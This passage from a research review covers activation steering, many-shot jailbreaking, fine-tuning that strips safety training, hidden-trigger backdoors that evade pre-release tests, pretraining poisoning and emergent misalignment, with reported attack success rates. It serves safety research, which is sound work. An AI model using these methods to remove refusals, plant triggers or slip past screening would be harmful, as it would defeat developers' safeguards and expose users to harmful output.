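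At layer k, their push is

u_k = (β_k − v_kᵀz_k)·K_k v_k,

where z_k is the current activation, v_k the steering direction and β_k the desired component along it. K_k is a matrix calculated beforehand from the Jacobians. Since K_k v_k is a fixed vector, the method amounts to ordinary vector addition with a multiplier that shrinks to zero as the activation approaches its target.

Using the same K_k for every prompt makes sense only if the Jacobians are similar from prompt to prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, their similarity reached about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers, but was only about 0.5 in the middle layers even for related prompts. The feedback has to compensate for these differences between prompts.

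Skifstad and colleagues also tested a PID controller with the same targets and live feedback but no Jacobians, which isolates what planning adds:

| Model and measure | Unsteered | PID with live feedback | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: toxic continuations | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Llama-3-8B: perplexity | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: toxic continuations | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |
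| Qwen2.5-32B: truthful and informative answers | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: MMLU when steered for truthfulness | 82.8% | 79.2% | 75.4% |

Most of the improvement came from live feedback towards a good target. Planning helped further on Llama, but its advantage on toxicity in the larger Qwen model was within the reported error. The gain in truthfulness came with a loss of general knowledge. These comparisons don't include the energy used, so they don't show that planning achieved the same effect with less input.

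Planning also takes a lot of computation, because K_k has as many rows and columns as the activation has numbers. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) studies a video model whose activations have 87,859,200 numbers. A full K_k would have almost 8 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the method works in a much smaller space, like Nettasinghe and Joseph's.

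Moving a model's activations to a target does not guarantee the intended behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing harmful requests, pushing only the last token's activation eliminated explicit refusals, but just 14% of the replies complied with the request. Pushing every token's activation raised this to 77%. An energy figure for the last token alone can therefore measure a push that fails to produce the intended behaviour. In *Mean-field Token Steering*, Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026) derive the least-effort way to move a whole population of tokens, with a different push for each. So far they have tested it on points on a circle and a sphere, not on a language model.

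### Gramians for Mamba

Mamba is an alternative to the attention-based design of most language models. Each layer keeps a state s and updates it with every token x_t by the rule s_t = A·s_{t−1} + B·x_t. Here, time is the position in the text rather than the layer, and the rule is already linear in s, so the Gramian seems well suited to it.

*X-VMamba* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) gives a formula for the case where each component of the state evolves separately. The Gramian for component i is ‖B_i‖²/(1 − a_i²), where a_i is the fraction of the component that survives from one token to the next. If ‖B_i‖ is 1 and 90% survives, the Gramian is 5.3 and a unit shift takes 0.19 units of energy. If only 10% survives, the shift takes 0.99. Components that fade slowly take less energy to move because pushes at many tokens add up. The formula treats A and B as fixed, but in Mamba they depend on the input,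 so a push also changes how its own effect carries forward.

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) measures an "Influence Score" instead of a minimum energy. The score combines how strongly a token changes the state, how long the change lasts and how strongly the state affects the layer's output. In three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average score was 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third.

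The score covers effects within one layer and leaves out how later layers amplify or weaken a change made earlier, so it does not show that steering Mamba takes the least energy in late layers. Finding the layer that takes the least energy would require pushing each one and measuring the change in the final output, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did for GPT-2.

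## Trading examples in the prompt against steering strength

A developer can also change a model's output by putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. Anyone who controls both the prompt and the activations can combine a few examples with a strong steering vector, or many examples with a weak one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares examples and steering on a single scale, the log-odds of the behaviour.

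### Slowly, then suddenly

Many-shot prompting places dozens or hundreds of examples in one prompt. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used it to make safety-trained models misbehave, and found that the effect followed a power law up to hundreds of examples. The first few examples usually change little. The behaviour then becomes common over a fairly narrow range of example counts, after which its frequency levels off.

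Log-odds turn this S-shaped curve into something simpler. If a behaviour has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, about 2% to −4, and about 98% to +4. Bigelow and colleagues propose that

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative for a behaviour that the model rarely shows.
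- m is the steering strength, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength.
- N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they contribute.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. At α = 0, every example counts equally. At α = 0.5, doubling the total effect takes four times as many examples.

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts the result back into a probability. One equation in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would make examples suppress the behaviour they demonstrate. Under the paper's own definition of the log-odds, the formula is correct without that sign.

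The effects of the examples and the steering add up because of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence for it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If, for example, the hypothesis is that the answers in the prompt come from a psychopath, an ideal reasoner would add the same amount to the log odds for each matching answer. Earlier experiments suggested that the n-th example instead adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), so the total over N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α).

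The steering term depends on the assumptions that activations represent a concept along one direction and that the log-odds increase linearly with the activation's component in that direction. Under these assumptions, adding a given vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the prompt. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, which the model then updates using the evidence from the examples in the prompt.

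### The crossover

The crossover N* is the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives γ·N^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and therefore

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a·m + b is already zero or more, the behaviour needs no examples. Suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The crossover is then (4 − m)², which is 16 examples without steering, 4 at m = 2 and 25 at m = −1. The full formula gives these probabilities:

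| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 25 | 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The number of examples that steering can replace depends on the target probability. For a target of 50%, two units of steering reduce the number of examples needed from 16 to 4, replacing 12. For a target of 98.2%, the same two units reduce it from 64 to 36, replacing 28. Later examples have less effect, so it takes more of them to match the same amount of steering.

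Two combinations that give the same probability can also respond differently to further examples. In the example, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples at m = 2 both give 50%. Nine more examples raise the first to 73% and the second to 83%, because each added example has a larger effect when the prompt contains fewer of them.

### Five personas and up to 128 examples

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions. Each yes-or-no question asks whether the model would make a given statement. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" matches the persona in half the questions and "no" in the other half, so a model cannot succeed by repeating whichever word it has just seen.

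The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B with 0 to 128 examples in the prompt and a steering vector added at one layer. For each combination of example count and steering strength, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a new question, and averaged the probability of the persona-matching answer. They fitted the four constants separately for each set of questions.

To check the fit, the researchers repeatedly left out about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points. On Gemma-2-9B, both were 0.97. The formula also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although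 that model took on the personas after only a few examples.

The fit was looser, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. In a task outside the persona sets, Llama-3.1-8B had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. This took many more examples, but the correlation was still 0.96.

These correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because many of the measurements lie on the plateau where the persona-matching answer is almost certain, and any curve that levels off in about the right place will match them. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used for the fit. The check never held out the longer prompts, so it doesn't show whether results from 10 examples would predict those from 100, which is what a safety tester would most like to know.

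In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of test without steering and with a different Bayesian formula. On small models trained on artificial data, they fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formulas to whole curves, and the average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168. A good fit to an S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons in a Bayesian way.

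### Why a small change can flip the answer

A shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Adding one unit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 1.8% only to 4.7%. A developer who tests a steering vector far from the crossover may therefore see almost no effect, then see a large effect from the same vector with a longer prompt.

Greedy decoding makes the change more abrupt. In the worked example without steering, the probability of the persona-matching answer is 47% with 15 examples and 53% with 17. A model that samples at random would behave almost the same in both cases, but a model that always picks the more likely answer would switch to the persona-matching one. Changing the steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1 at 16 examples would have the same effect.

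Testers get less warning of a behaviour that is rarer at the start, because its probability rises over a proportionally narrower range of examples. With b = −4, the probability climbs from 10% to 90% between about 3 and 38 examples, a twelvefold range. With b = −10 and the other constants unchanged, it does so between about 61 and 149 examples, less than a threefold range. In the second case, a tester who stopped at 25 examples would measure a probability of 0.7% and might conclude that the behaviour was under control.

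Safety training can delay the crossover by lowering b or by weakening the effect of each example. In the worked example, lowering b from −4 to −6 moves the crossover from 16 to 36 examples, and halving γ instead moves it to 64. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still produced it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version to refuse after long runs of bad examples. This reduced the slope of the curve as well as changing its starting point, so safety training can do more than Arora and colleagues observed.

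### Where the formula stops working

A model's agreement with a statement about manipulating people may not mean that it will manipulate them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, steering vectors changed answers to personality questionnaires but had little visible effect on open-ended replies, such as a response to an unhappy customer, though personality may be hard to detect in such short scenarios. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure what a model states separately from the actions it takes through software tools. A test of the crossover on real conduct would need a similar separation.

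The formula also fails at large steering strengths. It predicts that the probability keeps approaching 100%, but in the experiments it fell back towards 50%, even with very long prompts. Since 50% is chance level on a yes-or-no question, a model that has stopped making sense can give the same result as one at the crossover. On Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held for strengths between −3 and 3 on the three "dark" personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. The researchers tested 33 strengths from −10 to 10 but used only 29 in the fits, presumably leaving out the four most extreme. The high correlations would then describe only the range in which steering still works.

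On some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect, which means that a in the formula is close to zero. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes the same problem in experiments by Tan and colleagues, where many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and some moved in the opposite direction, as if a were negative.

The constants describe averages over 100 sequences of examples, so they don't predict when a particular prompt will change the answer. Suppose half of the sequences flip the answer at 8 examples and the other half at 32. Between 8 and 32 examples, the average stays at 50%, even though each sequence flips the answer abruptly. An attacker can choose a sequence that works at 8, so an overseer who relies on the average crossover would overestimate the number of examples an attack needs.

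More examples do not always help. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured the accuracy of five models given up to eight examples. Llama 3.3 70B's F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell by 0.27 when the model received two examples and partly recovered as more were added. A formula in which every example adds to the log-odds cannot produce this drop.

Because some behaviours never reach 100%, *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) adds a floor and a ceiling to the formula. The crossover, N*, is then the point where the probability is halfway between them. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 70%, the probability at N* is 40%, so the behaviour is still less likely than not. The paper uses this version to study how Llama-3.1-8B learns the layout of a network from random walks through it. Its evidence suggests that the model both infers the overall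 structure and copies steps it has seen, so an S-shaped curve can come from a mixture of processes.

### Coin flips, stories and long conversations

The formula assumes that the vector stays on while the model reads the examples. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a vector that was added only once. Models read a record of coin flips, had the vector added at the end of the record to change the predicted chance of heads, and then read sixteen new flips. At most 12% of the vector's effect survived in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of a real record of flips. The new flips caused the loss, since a neutral passage of the same length did not remove the vector's effect. The newer Qwen3.8-27B kept 40% of the vector's effect in one version of the test, more than it kept of a real record's effect. A vector that stays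 on throughout acts as a constant shift in the log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues assume.

The same experiments show that the number of examples is an unreliable measure of their influence. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a written-out record of 64 flips had as much influence as 20 to 53 new flips. A sentence that gave only the totals had as much influence as 9 to 151 new flips. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, both forms had as much influence as 58 to 67 new flips. Reports of how many examples a behaviour takes should therefore also state the format of the examples and whether the model reasons before it answers.

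Evidence is harder to count in ordinary text than in coin flips. In *Stories in Space*, a follow-up on short stories, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence how happy, sad or angry the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and the amount of evidence varied so much between passages that the researchers found such curves hard to model directly. Steering still shifted the ratings for the target emotion, but it also changed those for related emotions. A vector for sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, a side effect that a formula for one behaviour leaves out.

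*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that when models wrote training text freely, steering usually helped less if the prompt contained examples. The formula would predict this if the examples had already brought the text close to its best quality, because a given shift in log-odds would then add little. But this doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B appeared to benefit from combining examples with steering.

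The two methods can also have equal effects on the output while working differently inside the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that common steering methods do not reproduce the changes that prompts make to the activations. Vectors with a separate strength for each token came closer and steered better, though prompts still worked better for complex instructions.

No one seems to have tested the crossover formula on the behaviour of a frontier model. The nearest evidence, on how an assistant's persona drifts over long conversations, does not resemble a steady build-up of examples. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that simulated conversations about therapy and philosophy moved models away from their usual persona, while those about coding and writing caused only slight drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on transcripts of much longer coding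 sessions and found substantial drift in some, but the drift was not slow and uniform. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens after the session moved all 23 back towards their usual assistant style.

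## How few training examples undo safety training, and why

Fine-tuning a model on examples has a more lasting effect than putting them in its prompt. Most published measurements of how few examples fine-tuning needs are about undoing safety training. In the best-known result, from 2023, fine-tuning a commercial model on ten examples removed most of its refusals.

### Examples, passes and dollars

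An experimenter first gives the original model a fixed set of harmful requests and records the share of harmful answers as a baseline. The experimenter then fine-tunes copies of the model on different numbers of examples and gives each copy the same requests. A damaged model may stop refusing simply because it no longer recognises what a request is about, so the experimenter also has to test general ability before and after fine-tuning. A report of how much training was used needs to include the number of different examples, the number of passes over them, and the price.

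Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used 330 requests in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After five passes over examples of harmful answers, the rates were as follows:

| Model | Untouched | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
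| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That price covers only the training. Qi and colleagues took their examples from an existing dataset, so other people had already done much of the work of writing them. Ten examples worked about as well as 100 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have needed fewer than ten. Llama's rate levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50 examples.

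The number of training passes hardly mattered with the 100 harmful examples, but it mattered a great deal with a different set of ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate was 7.3% after three passes over this set, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Training on "ten examples" can therefore mean 30 exposures or 100, with very different results. The testers also added the special wording used in the training examples to every request, so the method combined prompting with fine-tuning. That wording alone did not get a harmful answer from the model before fine-tuning.

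### From ten examples to one prompt

The next studies used more examples. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) retrained several open models on 100 harmful examples. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reported a 95% success rate with 340. These counts are also only upper limits on the number needed, and the studies used different requests and judges, so the higher counts don't show that models had become more resistant.

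Researchers later hid the harmful examples among ordinary ones. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, describes a 2025 study in which a dataset with 2% harmful examples got past OpenAI's screening. Training on it reduced GPT-4o's refusals on standard benchmarks by up to 95.8%.

Researchers at Microsoft then undid safety training with a single prompt. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, used reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring several of the model's answers to the prompt. Developers normally use this technique to improve a model, but here the judge rewarded harmful compliance. The prompt was comparatively mild and came without an example answer. Training raised the rate of harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories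 of unsafe request.

The researchers rated each method by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of general ability the model kept. Averaged over 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, training on the single prompt scored 79%, and training on a larger set of prompts scored 81%. These averages can hide damage to particular abilities. After single-prompt training, GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU rose from 49% to 55%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 69% to 59%.

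Although the training used only one prompt, every answer the model wrote served as a training example, together with its score, and the judge had to read them all. Ten hand-written examples already include ten finished answers. Here the judge supplied the missing information, so the attacker provides less text but uses more computing.

Microsoft (2026), describing its own experiment, adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. The experiment shows how fragile that training is when someone can change the weights, but not that an ordinary user could get the same answers from an unmodified model.

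### Ordinary data weakens refusals too

Companies often fine-tune a model without intending to change what it refuses. Qi and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. One pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Training on harmful examples had made both models much less safe than this.

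Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger effect with far less data. They trained newer models on 100 examples from Alpaca and tested them on a benchmark from Qi and colleagues' work. The harmful-answer rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 5,000 examples, Llama's rate was slightly lower, at 71.2%.

Training on 100 examples did more harm in 2026 than training on the whole collection did in 2023, which the number of examples cannot explain. Guo and colleagues made five passes instead of one and used settings that changed the weights more aggressively. Qi and colleagues had already found that such settings weaken safety. The models and judges also differed.

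The training seems to have been harsh, because it also reduced general ability. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited compared with the loss of safety. That description fits Qwen better than Llama, since Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples.

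Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, had a very different result. After LoRA training on the same 100 examples, Llama gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and scored 68.2% on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, its harmful-answer rate was 44.8%. A company that customises a model with LoRA may therefore see no loss of safety with a small dataset but a large loss after adding more data.

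Someone can also design harmless-looking data to weaken refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that 1,000 of these examples lowered the safety scores of open models by over 60% on average, and that adding more had little further effect. Plain fine-tuning on benign data did not account for the drop. Three closed commercial models also became less safe, although the examples contained no harmful content for a screening system to find.

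Screening had missed much more obvious attacks in 2023. None of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples triggered the checks that OpenAI then applied to fine-tuning data. A GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But the judge missed the ten examples that looked innocent but weren't.

A hosting company can also test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. Qi and colleagues showed how such a test might miss harmful behavior. They trained a model to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. The model answered harmfully 4.2% of the time in an ordinary test and 63.3% when the phrase was present. These experiments don't measure how often today's fine-tuning services would stop an attack, because that depends on checks companies can change at any time.

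### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause kinds of misbehaviour that never appear in the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

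Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. Training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Emergent misalignment can also occur in models without safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found similar rates of it in versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training after both were trained on bad advice.

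When a model is trained on six thousand examples, most of them may be unnecessary. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on up to 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They tested it on 44 general questions, with ten answers to each, and repeated their filtering experiments with 12 random seeds.

| Training data | Passes | Broad misalignment |
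|---|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 1 | About 45% |
| 295 examples (5%) | 1 | About the same as the full set |
| 59 examples (1%) | 1 | Little |
| The 59 most influential examples | About 100 | Most of the full effect |
| The 59 least influential examples | About 100 | Hardly any increase |

In the runs with 59 examples, the researchers used as many weight updates as for the full set, so each example appeared about 100 times. Reporting only that 59 examples were enough would omit that they were selected and repeated.

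The choice of examples also mattered in larger sets. With 295 examples, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which ones Paulo and colleagues used. To rank the examples, they trained a model on the full set, collected its answers to test questions, and estimated how much each training example had contributed to the bad answers. Finding a small effective set therefore required the full set. The ranking worked best on the model that had produced it, so an attacker could not rely on a ranking made for another model.

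Good training examples seem to counteract bad ones. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. By that measure, a dataset of 6,000 examples could contain more than 4,000 insecure ones without causing emergent misalignment, although 295 pieces of bad advice on their own were enough for OLMo. The models and subjects differ, so this comparison doesn't show how strongly good examples counteract bad ones, but it suggests that the proportion of bad data matters as well as the amount.

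Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a substantial effect with a much lower proportion of harmful data. They trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on answers that stereotyped people in photographs by race. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the model's misalignment score on unrelated image questions was 39.12, compared with 1.37 before training and 70.71 when all the data was harmful.

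The 10% result needs checking because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different condition, in which all the data was harmful but fine-tuning changed fewer parameters. The score is an average severity from 0 to 100, not a percentage of answers, and it uses only the worst of three answers to each question. Using the worst answer can make occasional misbehaviour look common, since a model that misbehaves in 30% of its answers will do so at least once in three tries about 66% of the time. Gulati and Raval report that averaging the three answers gave the same trends but different scores.

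The number of examples may not be the best measure of dose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that in most runs misalignment rose logarithmically as the model's loss on its training data fell, so how well the model has learned the narrow task may matter more. Consistent with this, when OLMo was trained on the 20% of examples with the least influence on broad misalignment, it also learned the bad career advice less well, giving it just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics also increased emergent misalignment in the one model tested.

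The number of training examples that appears sufficient also depends on the test questions. Gulati and Raval's model, trained entirely on harmful image data, had a misalignment score of 71 on questions with images and 41 on questions with text alone. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format similar to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

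Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would produce misbehaviour before any training. They measured how far the original model's activations for each question were from its average activation for the training prompts. Questions farther away produced less misbehaviour after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well the method works for a single question, because they averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer with the best correlation. Still, a test far from the training data could miss misbehaviour that a closer test would find.

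Researchers disagree about what the narrow data changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that they associate with a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models. They also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, and they take this as a sign that training draws on something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this view, since removing persona-related directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment.

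Li and colleagues argue that there is no single direction of this kind. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar to each other, but the one from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. These results are strong evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset, but persona features may still drive the effect in particular cases, as the experiments on GPT-4o suggest.

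### Poisoned documents in pretraining

The attacks described so far require fine-tuning a finished model. Someone who can only publish text online might instead try to plant examples in the data a developer collects for pretraining. Earlier work generally assumed that such an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

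In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size tested to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so they needed a smaller percentage of poisoned documents.

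This is probably because the trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so extra clean text gives the model no evidence against the link between the phrase and the gibberish. In emergent misalignment, the good examples answer the same kinds of requests as the bad ones, which may be why the proportion matters there.

In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a rare phrase, a simple behaviour that competes with little else the models have learned. This does not show that 250 documents could make a large model ignore its safety training. The largest model in the main tests had 13 billion parameters, and a behaviour planted in pretraining would also have to survive the later stages of training. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the same researchers found that the number of examples needed to make a model give harmful answers after a trigger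 was nearly constant, but this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Ten examples can't teach a model much about chemistry or hacking. Researchers explaining the fine-tuning results therefore assume that the model learned to produce harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training only keeps it from doing so. Russinovich and colleagues' experiment on image generators fits this assumption. Training on one category of prohibited image affected other categories less than it did in the language models, and the team suggests that the generator may never have learned some of the other content well. The explanations differ on which part of the model's behaviour the examples change.

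One possible explanation is that safety training mainly affects how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. A model that gets past those tokens without refusing tends to answer the request. If this explanation is right, a few examples should be enough to undo safety training, because every example of compliance demonstrates the same small change.

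Guo and colleagues tested how much the opening tokens of an answer matter. They gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 refusals and another copy about 10,000, then trained both on 100 everyday examples. Making each answer start with a fixed refusal phrase reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. The opening therefore matters a great deal, but the copy with 256 refusals still gave a harmful answer after the refusal phrase about a third of the time.

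Another possible explanation is that refusals depend on a single direction in the model's activations, so a small change to the weights could disable them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such direction made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

This doesn't by itself determine how many examples are needed, but simple arithmetic suggests why the number might be low. Suppose each training example pushes the model one unit away from refusing and three units in some unrelated direction that differs from example to example. After ten examples, the pushes away from refusing total 10 units, while the unrelated pushes partly cancel and total about 3 × √10, or 9.5. After 100 examples, the totals are 100 and 30. The push away from refusing soon dominates,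 and it also applies to requests that were not in the training data.

Later experiments suggest that refusals depend on more than one fixed direction. Halloran removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models. Refusals fell by an average of 74% in the three instruction-following models but by only 29% in the three reasoning models. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which may give them more opportunities to decide to refuse. Fine-tuning on a dataset that included harmful examples reduced refusals by 62% in the instruction-following models and 45% in the reasoning models, so it affected the reasoning models more than removing the direction did.

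When Russinovich and colleagues removed four related directions from Gemma-2-9B, the model still refused 12 of 42 harmful requests. They then found the corresponding directions in a copy retrained on their single prompt. When they removed those from the original model, it refused 26 of the 42. The two sets of directions overlap but differ, so the retraining changed how the model represents refusals as well as how often it refuses.

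A third explanation, elasticity, is that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that new training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Since safety training uses far less data than pretraining, its effects should be lost first. This predicts that a few examples can be enough to undo safety training, and that a larger safety dataset should provide more protection.

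Guo and colleagues' results give that second prediction only weak support. Both forms of extra safety training had brought the harmful-answer rate to zero before the models saw the 100 everyday examples. The rates afterwards were:

| Extra safety training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 256 refusals | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 refusals | 59.6% | 67.5% |

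The larger safety dataset did better than the smaller one in both models, but only Llama ended up safer than it would have been with no extra training. The general-ability scores are also hard to reconcile with elasticity. Most of the knowledge that MMLU tests comes from pretraining, which should make it durable, yet 5,000 everyday examples brought Llama's score close to chance.

Guo and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the retrained model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. When they converted each layer's activations into token scores, signs of refusal still grew stronger through the later layers, but signs of compliance grew faster. A few safety examples were also enough to restore refusals, which is easier to explain if the model could still detect harmful requests.

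Their main causal test provides less evidence than it seems to. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. But a model computes its next token directly from that activation, so copying it is almost the same as copying the answer. They also found that refusals had become 11 times as sensitive to changes in the last layer's weights. That could be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause, because the measure they used generally rises when a refusal becomes less likely.

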